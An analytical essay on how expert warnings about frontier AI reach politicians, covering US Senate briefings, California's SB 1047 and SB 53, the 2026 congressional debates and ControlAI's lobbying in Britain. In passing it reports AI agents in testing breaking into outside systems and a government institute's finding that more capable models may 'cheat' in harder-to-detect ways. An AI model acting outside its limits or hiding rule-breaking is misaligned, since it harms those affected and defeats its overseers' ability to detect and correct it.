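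AI experts also differ from ozone and climate experts in who employs them. Most ozone and climate researchers worked for universities or governments, and they could measure the atmosphere without permission from DuPont or Exxon. Many AI experts work for the companies that the rules would cover. Nutt lost an unpaid advisory post but kept his university job, whereas an AI company researcher who contradicts her employer could lose her income and her access to the models.

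People who fear a catastrophe from AI can cite the ozone layer, where early action worked, while people who fear needless rules can cite genetically modified crops in Europe, where strict rules stayed in place despite years of favorable safety opinions. Either comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how dangerous AI is.

Four famous disputes also can't show how often governments follow expert advice. Few people write about a ministry that quietly accepted a recommendation, so famous cases overrepresent conflict. Even if someone had picked four cases at random, and governments had followed the experts in two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Counting what ministers did with every recommendation from a body such as the drugs council would give a much better estimate, at least for that body.

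## What happened when the same warnings reached everyone

On the information view, politicians should largely agree once they have all heard the same evidence. Three times since 2023, American politicians have heard much the same warnings at about the same time, which provides a rough test of that view. Each time, they found it easier to agree that AI was worrying than to agree on a rule.

### A classified briefing for the Senate

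In July 2023 US senators received their first classified briefing on AI. The speakers included the director of national intelligence, the deputy secretary of defense and the head of the White House science office. None of them worked for an AI company, which removes one common reason for distrusting such warnings.

Senators left the briefing more concerned but without a shared plan, according to The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. Chris Coons, a Democrat, was "more concerned than ever" and thought the Senate needed to legislate. Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, wanted people to know when political content came from AI but doubted that Congress could manage many other uses. Mike Lee, a Republican, didn't want to ignore the risks or "squelch" the technology with regulation.

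Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, gave two reasons for holding back on regulation. He said he didn't know enough about AI to understand what Congress would be regulating, which is what the information view would predict. He also said that if the United States forbade some capability, another country would develop it anyway. A longer briefing on the technology could have addressed the first reason but not the second.

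One senator called the session a "30,000-foot" introduction, so it can't show what thorough instruction would do. But senators had more chances to learn. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organized nine closed forums with technology executives and other invited guests. In 2024, his bipartisan working group published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that there was little follow-up.

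Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that because Schumer held the forums in private, the press and public never learned why Congress needed to act, which helped sink several bipartisan bills. They had objected to the private format from the start. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. On either account, by 2024 Congress needed pressure or agreement rather than another session with experts.

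### California's two bills

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their largest models from causing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, and in a joint letter they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, the collection of labeled images that helped start the deep learning boom. So Newsom heard from famous researchers on both sides.

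Some of their dispute was about what the bill said. Li feared that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would stop companies from releasing models that anyone can copy and modify. Supporters replied that Wiener had already amended the bill so that this requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Anyone could check this by reading the bill. Ng thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the general technology. His objection was harder to settle because it depends partly on a forecast about which approach prevents more harm, and partly on a judgment about who should answer for misuse.

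People on both sides also had money at stake. Li had founded a startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose organization cosponsored the bill, had cofounded a company that sold AI safety tools. He gave up his stake after opponents complained.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he wasn't rejecting the warning. His objections were to the rule:

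- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether a system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data, and set strict standards even for basic functions.
- It could hold back innovation that benefits the public.
- It didn't rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

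Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and others, to help California find a better approach. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener revised SB 53, a narrower bill, to follow much of the report, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
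| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Before release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
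| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Newsom's first objection also applies to SB 53, which likewise covers only the largest models, so it can't have been decisive on its own. He may have thought that nobody would mistake a disclosure law for control of the technology. He may also have cared more about the rule's cost, or about the companies, which resisted SB 53 less and in Anthropic's case endorsed it. He was a likely candidate for president, which may have influenced him too. His public statements are consistent with all of these explanations.

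The formula from the audit example can also account for both decisions. Suppose that SB 1047 would have removed 20% of the risk at a cost of 5, and that SB 53 removes 10% at a cost of 1, with the loss from a catastrophe still at 1,000. The threshold for p is then 5 / 200, or 2.5%, for the first bill and 1 / 100, or 1%, for the second. An official who puts the danger at 2% will veto one and sign the other. (These numbers are invented.)

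The episode gives some support to the view that experts and policymakers disagree because policymakers lack information. A governor asked for expert advice, got it and signed a law that drew on it. But the advice mainly helped to design a rule he could accept. Party affiliation explains little here, because a Democratic governor vetoed a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

### The warnings of September 2026

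In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside systems. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to make models more capable at a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him.

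Congress returned from its recess two days later. Trump called the fears a "hoax" and said the government already had great power over the companies. WLRN reports that he also questioned the leaders' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But if the rules really would ruin the companies, one could conclude that their leaders must be very worried to ask for them. Rules meant only to hold back smaller rivals wouldn't bankrupt the companies asking for them.

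Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also called the warnings overstated. He said companies could slow down voluntarily and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for AI bills, thought it "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American limits. These are strong arguments against the pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want, but much weaker ones against the other bills, since a company required to report its accidents can keep developing AI.

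David Sacks, Trump's adviser, made a narrower criticism. According to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*, he called it a hoax that AI would end civilization within a very short time, and said that any new measure had to make sense. Vice President JD Vance said that a company building Frankenstein should stop, or build a defense against it. Neither remark rules out every law, but both men left it to the companies to act first.

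### Splits in both parties

Other Republicans wanted the government to do more. Anna Paulina Luna, a congresswoman from Florida, called for a special session on AI. Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were already promoting a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Semafor's *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (2026) reports that Todd Young asked for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers to improve understanding of the threats. He made the request in a letter to Rubio, who had become secretary of state.

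Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax". He still wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to then put some of them into law. If interests explain the disagreement, retiring members should be freer to support regulation. Tillis spoke more freely about the danger, but the remedy he preferred stayed close to his party's. He is only one senator, though.

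Democrats disagreed about remedies too. Some backed Sanders's ban, while others preferred safety reviews or mandatory reports. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. But the party as a whole seemed ready to wait because it expected to control at least one chamber by January, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. A briefing on AI would not change that reason for waiting.

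The most promising negotiations were in the Senate, where the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revise a bill from 2023. Nobody had published the text, and reports of it varied. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. White relays a report that companies might need government approval before launching some models. OpenAI was the most supportive company. According to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself.

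By the end of September the talks had stalled, according to Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The negotiators all accepted that Congress should do something about catastrophic risk, but they couldn't agree on how much it should do.

Two bills on "kill switches" show how people can share a fear and still want different laws. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed requiring companies to keep such a switch and control it themselves. Semafor's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) quotes him calling a broader AI bill "impossible" before the midterms. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also let the government use the switch. Both bills address the risk that a system might get out of control, but they differ on whether to trust only the company, or also a government department,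 with the decision to stop it.

Preemption caused another split. Republicans usually want states to make their own rules, but their House leaders supported broad limits on state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed those limits. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, argued that companies couldn't survive 50 different sets of rules. A conservative campaigner for children's safety replied that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding technology companies accountable. The original FRONTIER Act lost support among Democrats and safety advocates because it would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A member of Congress could believe everything Amodei wrote and still vote against that bill if she expected California to protect people better than Congress would.

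At the end of September, Trump then signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press reports that the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and that the accord left room for regulation later. So the researchers got a version of the audits they had asked for, but without a law to enforce them. Trump could sign the accord without changing his mind about the danger, because a voluntary scheme does little harm if the danger isn't real.

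### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat supports a bill, it needs four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Afterwards, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

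In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But candidates in both parties had campaigned mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Of these, Congress responded fastest on electricity costs. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill with provisions to protect households from the cost of powering data centers, as Crowell & Moring note.

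Progress on frontier AI has been slower. Trahan's new draft of the FRONTIER Act adds disclosure and audits for companies whose AI systems help build new ones. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. More than two dozen members of both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, wants a select committee on AI. Cruz thinks taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming House Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel because they want to protect their own authority. In early December, Congress still had not agreed on which ideas should become law, or on preemption.

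### Which objections survived

Most of the objections that politicians raised from 2023 to 2026 were not about the facts of AI, and the new information left most of them standing:

| Objection | Who raised it | Kind | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about AI | Rubio, in 2023 | Fact | Heard less often; some still don't know which rules would work |
| The warnings are overstated | Trump, Johnson, Sacks | Forecast | Survived |
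| The companies have hidden motives | Trump | Fact, about interests | Survived |
| Slowing down would help China | Johnson, Guthrie | Forecast and value | Survived |
| Companies and existing laws can handle it | Trump, Johnson, Sacks | Forecast | Survived |
| Rules would hold back innovation | Lee, Newsom | Forecast and value | Faded in California once the bill demanded less |
| States should, or shouldn't, make their own rules | Both parties | Value and interest | Survived |
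| It is better to wait for the election | Many Democrats | Interest | Expired in November |

The break-ins showed that AI agents can act outside their limits, but not how likely agents are to cause a catastrophe. A politician who thought extinction very unlikely in June could therefore still think so in September. The break-ins also provided no new information about China, or about whether a law would work better than a promise. In the audit example's terms, the warnings were about p, while most of the remaining objections are about r and C.

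A supporter of the information view can fairly reply that politicians never heard the same thing. On September 14, Schumer was still demanding a classified briefing for all senators. Roll Call reported that Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch the next day. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Sanders invited senators of both parties to hear experts that week. However, an invitation from the sponsor of a ban may not have attracted the members who most needed persuading.

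The warnings they did hear were disputed and came largely from interested parties. LeCun and Sacks rejected the worst predictions, and Amodei and Altman run companies that any rule would affect. Coxon had quit, so he had less to gain from his warning, but he was one researcher. The 2023 briefing avoided this problem and still produced no agreement, though the technology was much less capable then.

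The House also had four working days left before members went home to campaign, so even members convinced by the warnings could do little. Leaders had reason to avoid a vote that would divide their party weeks before an election. Reporters quote politicians who say something striking, and those politicians may not be typical of the other 500 or so.

Comparing what the same person said at different times avoids a little of this problem. When Kennedy left the 2023 briefing, he said AI could make people's lives better, "if it doesn't kill us first". Three years later he was sponsoring a bill to keep an off switch. Young, who had helped organize the 2023 briefings, was asking the White House for more. Cruz, who has long favored light regulation, said after the midterms that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee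 on AI*. All three moved closer to the worried experts' view of the danger. None of them has endorsed a ban, and Kennedy's bill would leave companies in control of the switch.

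## How researchers brief governments, and what it achieves

A politician may hear that frontier AI is dangerous from a professor, a civil servant, a chief executive or a campaigner. All four may use the same words, but they have different jobs, and she has good reason to listen to each of them differently. The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for a scientific adviser in *The Honest Broker* (2007):

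- A pure scientist publishes research and leaves others to find a use for it.
- A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions without telling them what to do.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular policy.
- An honest broker sets out the possible policies and their likely effects, so that officials can choose by their own values.

Suppose a legislator asks about mandatory audits of AI companies. The pure scientist sends her latest paper on testing methods. The arbiter says how often auditors miss a dangerous ability. The advocate asks the legislator to vote for the bill, and the honest broker compares audits with incident reports, lawsuits and doing nothing.

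Pielke considers all four roles legitimate if advisers are open about which one they are playing. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", when someone claims to speak only for science while steering officials toward one policy. He also thinks the best role depends on the dispute. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast is nearly all they need. In a dispute about abortion, people want different things, so no forecast will settle it. AI policy includes disputes of both sorts. An arbiter can help determine whether a model can break into a bank's computers, but not whether a small risk of disaster justifies giving up a large benefit.

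In the 1970s the sociologist Carol Weiss found that a study rarely settled a government decision the way trials of reminder letters later did for some Brazilian mayors. More often, ideas from many studies slowly changed how officials saw a problem, until they took for granted ideas they could no longer trace to any paper. She called this the enlightenment function of research, and warned that weak findings spread the same way as good ones.

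The slow influence of briefings is hard to measure. A briefing that changes no votes this year might shape a law in 2030, but a campaigner whose briefings achieve nothing can claim the same. It helps to look for earlier signs of influence, such as politicians raising the subject without prompting.

### Who briefs whom

| Channel | Who speaks | Main audience | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio | Governments | Summarize the evidence |
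| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from around the world | UN member states | Summarize the evidence every year |
| Testing institutes | Government researchers | Ministers and agencies | Test models and report what they find |
| Committee testimony | Witnesses whom a committee invites | Legislators and the public | Answer the committee's questions |
| Company briefings | Executives and lobbyists | Ministers and legislators | Serve the company |
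| Fellowships | Technologists on a temporary posting | One legislator or committee | Help the office that hosts them |
| Campaign briefings | Advocates | Any politician who agrees to meet | Win support for a policy |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, came out in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Writers summarize published research and reviewers comment on the drafts, but the writers have the final say. The reviewers include an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Climate scientists have less freedom, because governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. Although that process is slow, a government can't easily disown the summary afterwards. The AI report's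 writers can publish faster and more bluntly, but no government has to accept what they write.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can all use it, and its unelected writers don't have to decide how much growth to give up for safety. They still make some judgments, such as which risks deserve a chapter.

The UN General Assembly set up its own panel in August 2025. Members serve in a personal capacity, no more than two can come from the same country, and their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel covers AI's opportunities and risks, but not its military uses. The United States voted against the appointment of the members in February 2026, so avoiding recommendations was not enough to win the trust of the government that matters most for frontier AI.

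### Testers inside government

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employs researchers to test the most advanced models, sometimes before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

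These institutes are the nearest thing governments have to a science arbiter on AI. The British one has studied what it calls "cheating", when a model acts outside its task or breaks the rules it was given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the institute found more capable models might cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Officials can use such a finding whatever their views on regulation.

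But the researchers depend on companies for access and on ministers for money. Companies have mostly given them access voluntarily, and may be less helpful to a tester who has embarrassed them. A tester who warns of danger may also get a bigger budget. Testers therefore have incentives both to understate danger and to overstate it, but neither incentive shows that a finding is wrong.

On November 29, 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They also said there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI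 could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham had the letter published and repeated the warning to a committee of MPs the next day. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said AI would top the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. When he took office in July, AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" subject for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

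The letter was not the only possible cause of all this. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. He had also telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. Tom Ough, a commentator whom The Week also quotes, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to make him act. A government institute can at least have an explanation ready for a prime minister who wants one because of events like these.

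American institutes may soon do more than advise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Testers with that power could demand access instead of asking for it. Companies might then volunteer less information, because anything they told the testers could delay a product.

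### Witnesses, executives and fellows

A committee hearing puts an expert's claims on the public record, where other experts can challenge them. But the committee's leaders usually choose most of the witnesses, so they can pick people who will say what they want to hear. In Canada, the witnesses at parliamentary hearings on AI risk included several people who want strict limits, among them Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher David Krueger. ControlAI, the campaign group that briefs politicians in Britain, says its work led to those hearings. Its head, Andrea Miotti, reported this on the Alignment Forum (Andrea, 2026) and was also a witness.

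Legislators also use hearings to apply pressure. Hashim and colleagues write that members of Congress "laid into" Jensen Huang of Nvidia when they questioned him in December 2026. Such a hearing may teach the members little about chips, but it can show companies and voters what Congress will no longer tolerate.

Company briefings are much more frequent, as the count of British ministers' meetings showed. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* quotes a blogger called Mass_Driver, who counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in the United States in 2024, though they lobby on taxes and privacy as well as AI. Executives are also sometimes the only people who know the answer. Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, which no professor could have told him. He could not check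 their replies himself, though his institute could check some of them.

Fellowships place technical people in legislatures. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and a newer program, TechCongress, sends technologists. Britain's Parliament takes doctoral students for about three months to help write neutral briefings. A fellow in a congressional office can answer a question minutes before a vote, and she learns the law that Rinehart found AI safety advocates didn't know. But she works for the legislator, who may only want evidence for a position he already holds.

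In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI catastrophe, was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices. Critics said the foundation was buying influence for one side of a divided field, which Horizon denied. The same objection applies to fellows funded by AI companies. A program could reduce the problem by raising money from donors who disagree with each other, or by asking Congress to pay.

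### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI openly seeks a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so its staff are issue advocates in Pielke's sense. Its backers include Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In late 2024 it began emailing British politicians, although it had no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff worked on this.

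García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for politicians interested in AI, but this was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than she expected. If nobody replied, she kept writing. Politicians who agreed to a meeting usually met two of ControlAI's staff for 45 minutes.

She opened by quoting a 2023 statement in which AI researchers and company heads said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She handed over the list of signatories, because politicians would recognize a name or two. She had found that if she began by saying herself that AI might cause human extinction, people would ask her to prove it, and she had no standing as a scientist. Then she explained that engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they can't fully explain how the systems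 work. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe. She also brought newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 87% of the public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

The meeting ended with a request to support a written statement. It repeats the 2023 warning about extinction, says that specialized AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. More than 100 politicians had signed by December 2025, although staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that none would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

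García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly just used ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks. She based this on her impression and did not test anyone. Her estimate is plausible, because an MP has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. One staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. Several said they usually heard from technology firms about AI's benefits.

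The early results are some of the best evidence for the information view. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed had publicly supported the statement. By May 2026, about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported it before a meeting had gone on to support it, according to lgonza and a coauthor. By then the statement had 125 signatories. García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react very differently, but found that a background in computer science, or a child who worked in technology, affected a meeting more than party did.

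### What the signatures show

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may have several causes. ControlAI's staff say they kept improving their pitch. Politicians they met later could also see that trusted colleagues had signed, and some were introduced by a supporter, so they may already have been sympathetic. The two figures may also cover different groups, because the later one explicitly excludes anyone who supported the statement before the meeting.

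The later figure also describes only those who agreed to meet. Suppose ControlAI had emailed 1,000 politicians, 160 had accepted and 78 of them had signed. (Only the 160 is close to a real figure.) Then 49% of those who came would have signed, but only 8% of those it emailed. Briefing the other 840 would probably work less well, since many of them had already decided the subject wasn't worth 45 minutes.

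Meetings may not explain all 125 signatures either. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. If each had involved one politician who wasn't yet a supporter, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have had to come from meetings with more than one politician, or from people who signed without needing a meeting to persuade them. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

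There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many politicians would have become worried anyway. García Martínez herself points to two other causes, the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. ControlAI could have tested its effect with little extra work, because three people couldn't brief everyone at once anyway. It could have put the 650 MPs in random order, written to the first half, and waited six months before writing to the rest. If MPs in the first half had then signed and spoken about AI risk in debates more often than the others, the campaign would have been the likely cause. Introductions between colleagues would have reduced the difference, but some of it should have remained.

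García Martínez also says growth sped up once 40 to 50 politicians had signed, and that the message was spreading faster and faster by early 2026. The totals don't clearly show this. ControlAI got its first 100 signatures in about 13 months, or about eight a month. It then took five months to go from 100 to 125, or at most five a month. The pace may have slowed because the easiest people to persuade signed first, or because the staff turned to organizing debates.

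To judge whether 125 was impressive, lgonza compared the campaign with eight others. Some readers will discount the comparison because of the assessors' ties to ControlAI, but they published the numbers for anyone to check. Four of the campaigns asked for a specific decision:

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Time | Signatures per year | Staff working on politicians | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
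| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | No law so far |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 | Climate Change Act, 2008 |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 | Referendum in 2016 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 | MPs adjourned debate on its bill in 2025 |

ControlAI did well for its size, especially since few politicians had heard of its subject. But the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, the two campaigns that got what they wanted, also had public support. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and 61% of voters already favored a referendum when the People's Pledge started. The Big Ask gained the support of 64% of MPs, while ControlAI had about 46 MPs, or 7%. Another 32 of ControlAI's signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures,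 which can't vote on a national AI law.

Signing a statement also commits a politician to much less than voting for a law. A Labour MP who signed was only asking the government to keep a promise from Labour's own manifesto, and "binding regulation" left open what the rules would be. ControlAI has since asked politicians to support a ban, which some who signed for regulation may oppose. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who has led the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include official recognition of the threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI. Someone who only wanted a ban might not have included the investment.

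### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

Supporters of the campaign have also proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 cosponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

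On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls it the first such bill in the world. The bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to Britain's security, such as making the authorities ineffective, rather than by how intelligent it is. The government did not support the bill, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

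The government may be taking powers of its own to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October ministers added a clause to the same cybersecurity bill that would let them do this. No other account confirms the clause's scope. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promises to pass the bill and describes its rules for hospitals, energy suppliers and data centers, but does not mention inspecting AI developers.

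Burnham warned MPs on November 30 but did not introduce a frontier AI bill. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common safeguards through the G20 before introducing a dedicated law. The British government has heard the warning from campaigners, company heads and its own scientists. The prime minister has repeated it in public, but Britain still relies mostly on companies' cooperation.

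Ignorance of the danger can no longer explain the government's delay. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities" for the delay under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that Burnham's government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Ministers who want an international agreement first also have a serious argument. Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so a British law alone might remove little of the risk.

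Supporters of a British law can reply that the EU already regulates foreign companies that sell in Europe. Waiting for an international agreement could also take a long time, because Trump has dismissed international guardrails. A government that wanted American investment, or an easy relationship with Trump, would find it convenient to wait for an agreement he might never sign. If the G20 leaders fail to agree when they meet in November 2027 and Britain still proposes no law, it will look as if the need for agreement wasn't the main obstacle.

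The briefings still have some value. Members of the House of Lords have debated a moratorium on superintelligence, which almost nobody in Parliament was discussing two years earlier. This resembles the slow influence Weiss described, although the break-ins and cyberattacks of 2026 would have started some of those debates anyway.

### Does advocacy cost trust?

ControlAI got politicians to commit themselves in writing, which no one has tried to do with a neutral report. People usually fear that scientists who campaign will lose the trust that made others listen to them. David Nutt's dismissal shows that ministers can lose trust in scientists who campaign.

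In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a message from an invented climate scientist and varied how strongly he argued for action. Participants' trust in him fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for action on climate change or for limits on emissions from coal plants. AI researchers may therefore risk little by asking for action, and more by naming a remedy their audience dislikes. But this was a single experiment about climate, and ministers may be less forgiving than the public.

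To build trust, García Martínez advises telling every party the same thing and admitting when a question is outside your expertise. She also says that politicians need arguments simple enough to repeat. That makes it hard to include the other side. The eminent signatories of the 2023 statement agreed that extinction is a risk worth reducing, not that governments should ban superintelligence. A politician who sees only their names might not realize that LeCun and Ng disagree with them, and might feel misled after meeting the two. An advocate who raised LeCun and Ng's objections first would probably get fewer signatures, but those who signed might be less likely to change their minds later.

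Neutral advisers keep more trust at first, but they can lose it later. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment called it biased even though it set out options without recommending any. Neutral reports can also have little effect by themselves. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, but his government didn't introduce a bill.

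Advocates do use neutral reports, though. García Martínez cited the International AI Safety Report in her briefings. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, uses it and a report from the AI Security Institute to argue that Britain should lead a pause. Citing these reports lets him draw on the credibility of scientists who would not make that recommendation themselves. If mostly one side does this, the other side may come to see the reports as campaign material. The reports' writers could guard against this by stating what they don't know as clearly as what they fear, as the institute's directors did in their letter.

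### Matching the channel to the disagreement

A legislator who has never thought about AI risk is probably best informed by a short meeting or a fellow in her office, because she won't read a long report. ControlAI's record suggests that there are many such politicians and that some will act on what they hear if they risk little by doing so. An advocate can fill this role, although a neutral briefer would give the legislator less reason to feel misled later.

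If the dispute is about present facts that companies keep private, such as what their models did in tests, another meeting with an outside academic won't help. Officials need testers with the legal right to see this information. Incident reports would also help by revealing some of it.

When experts disagree with one another, an advocate makes the problem worse by presenting only one side. The International AI Safety Report is more suitable in this case because it has to describe disagreements. A hearing with both a worried expert and a skeptical one is also more suitable, particularly if legislators ask them what evidence would change their minds.

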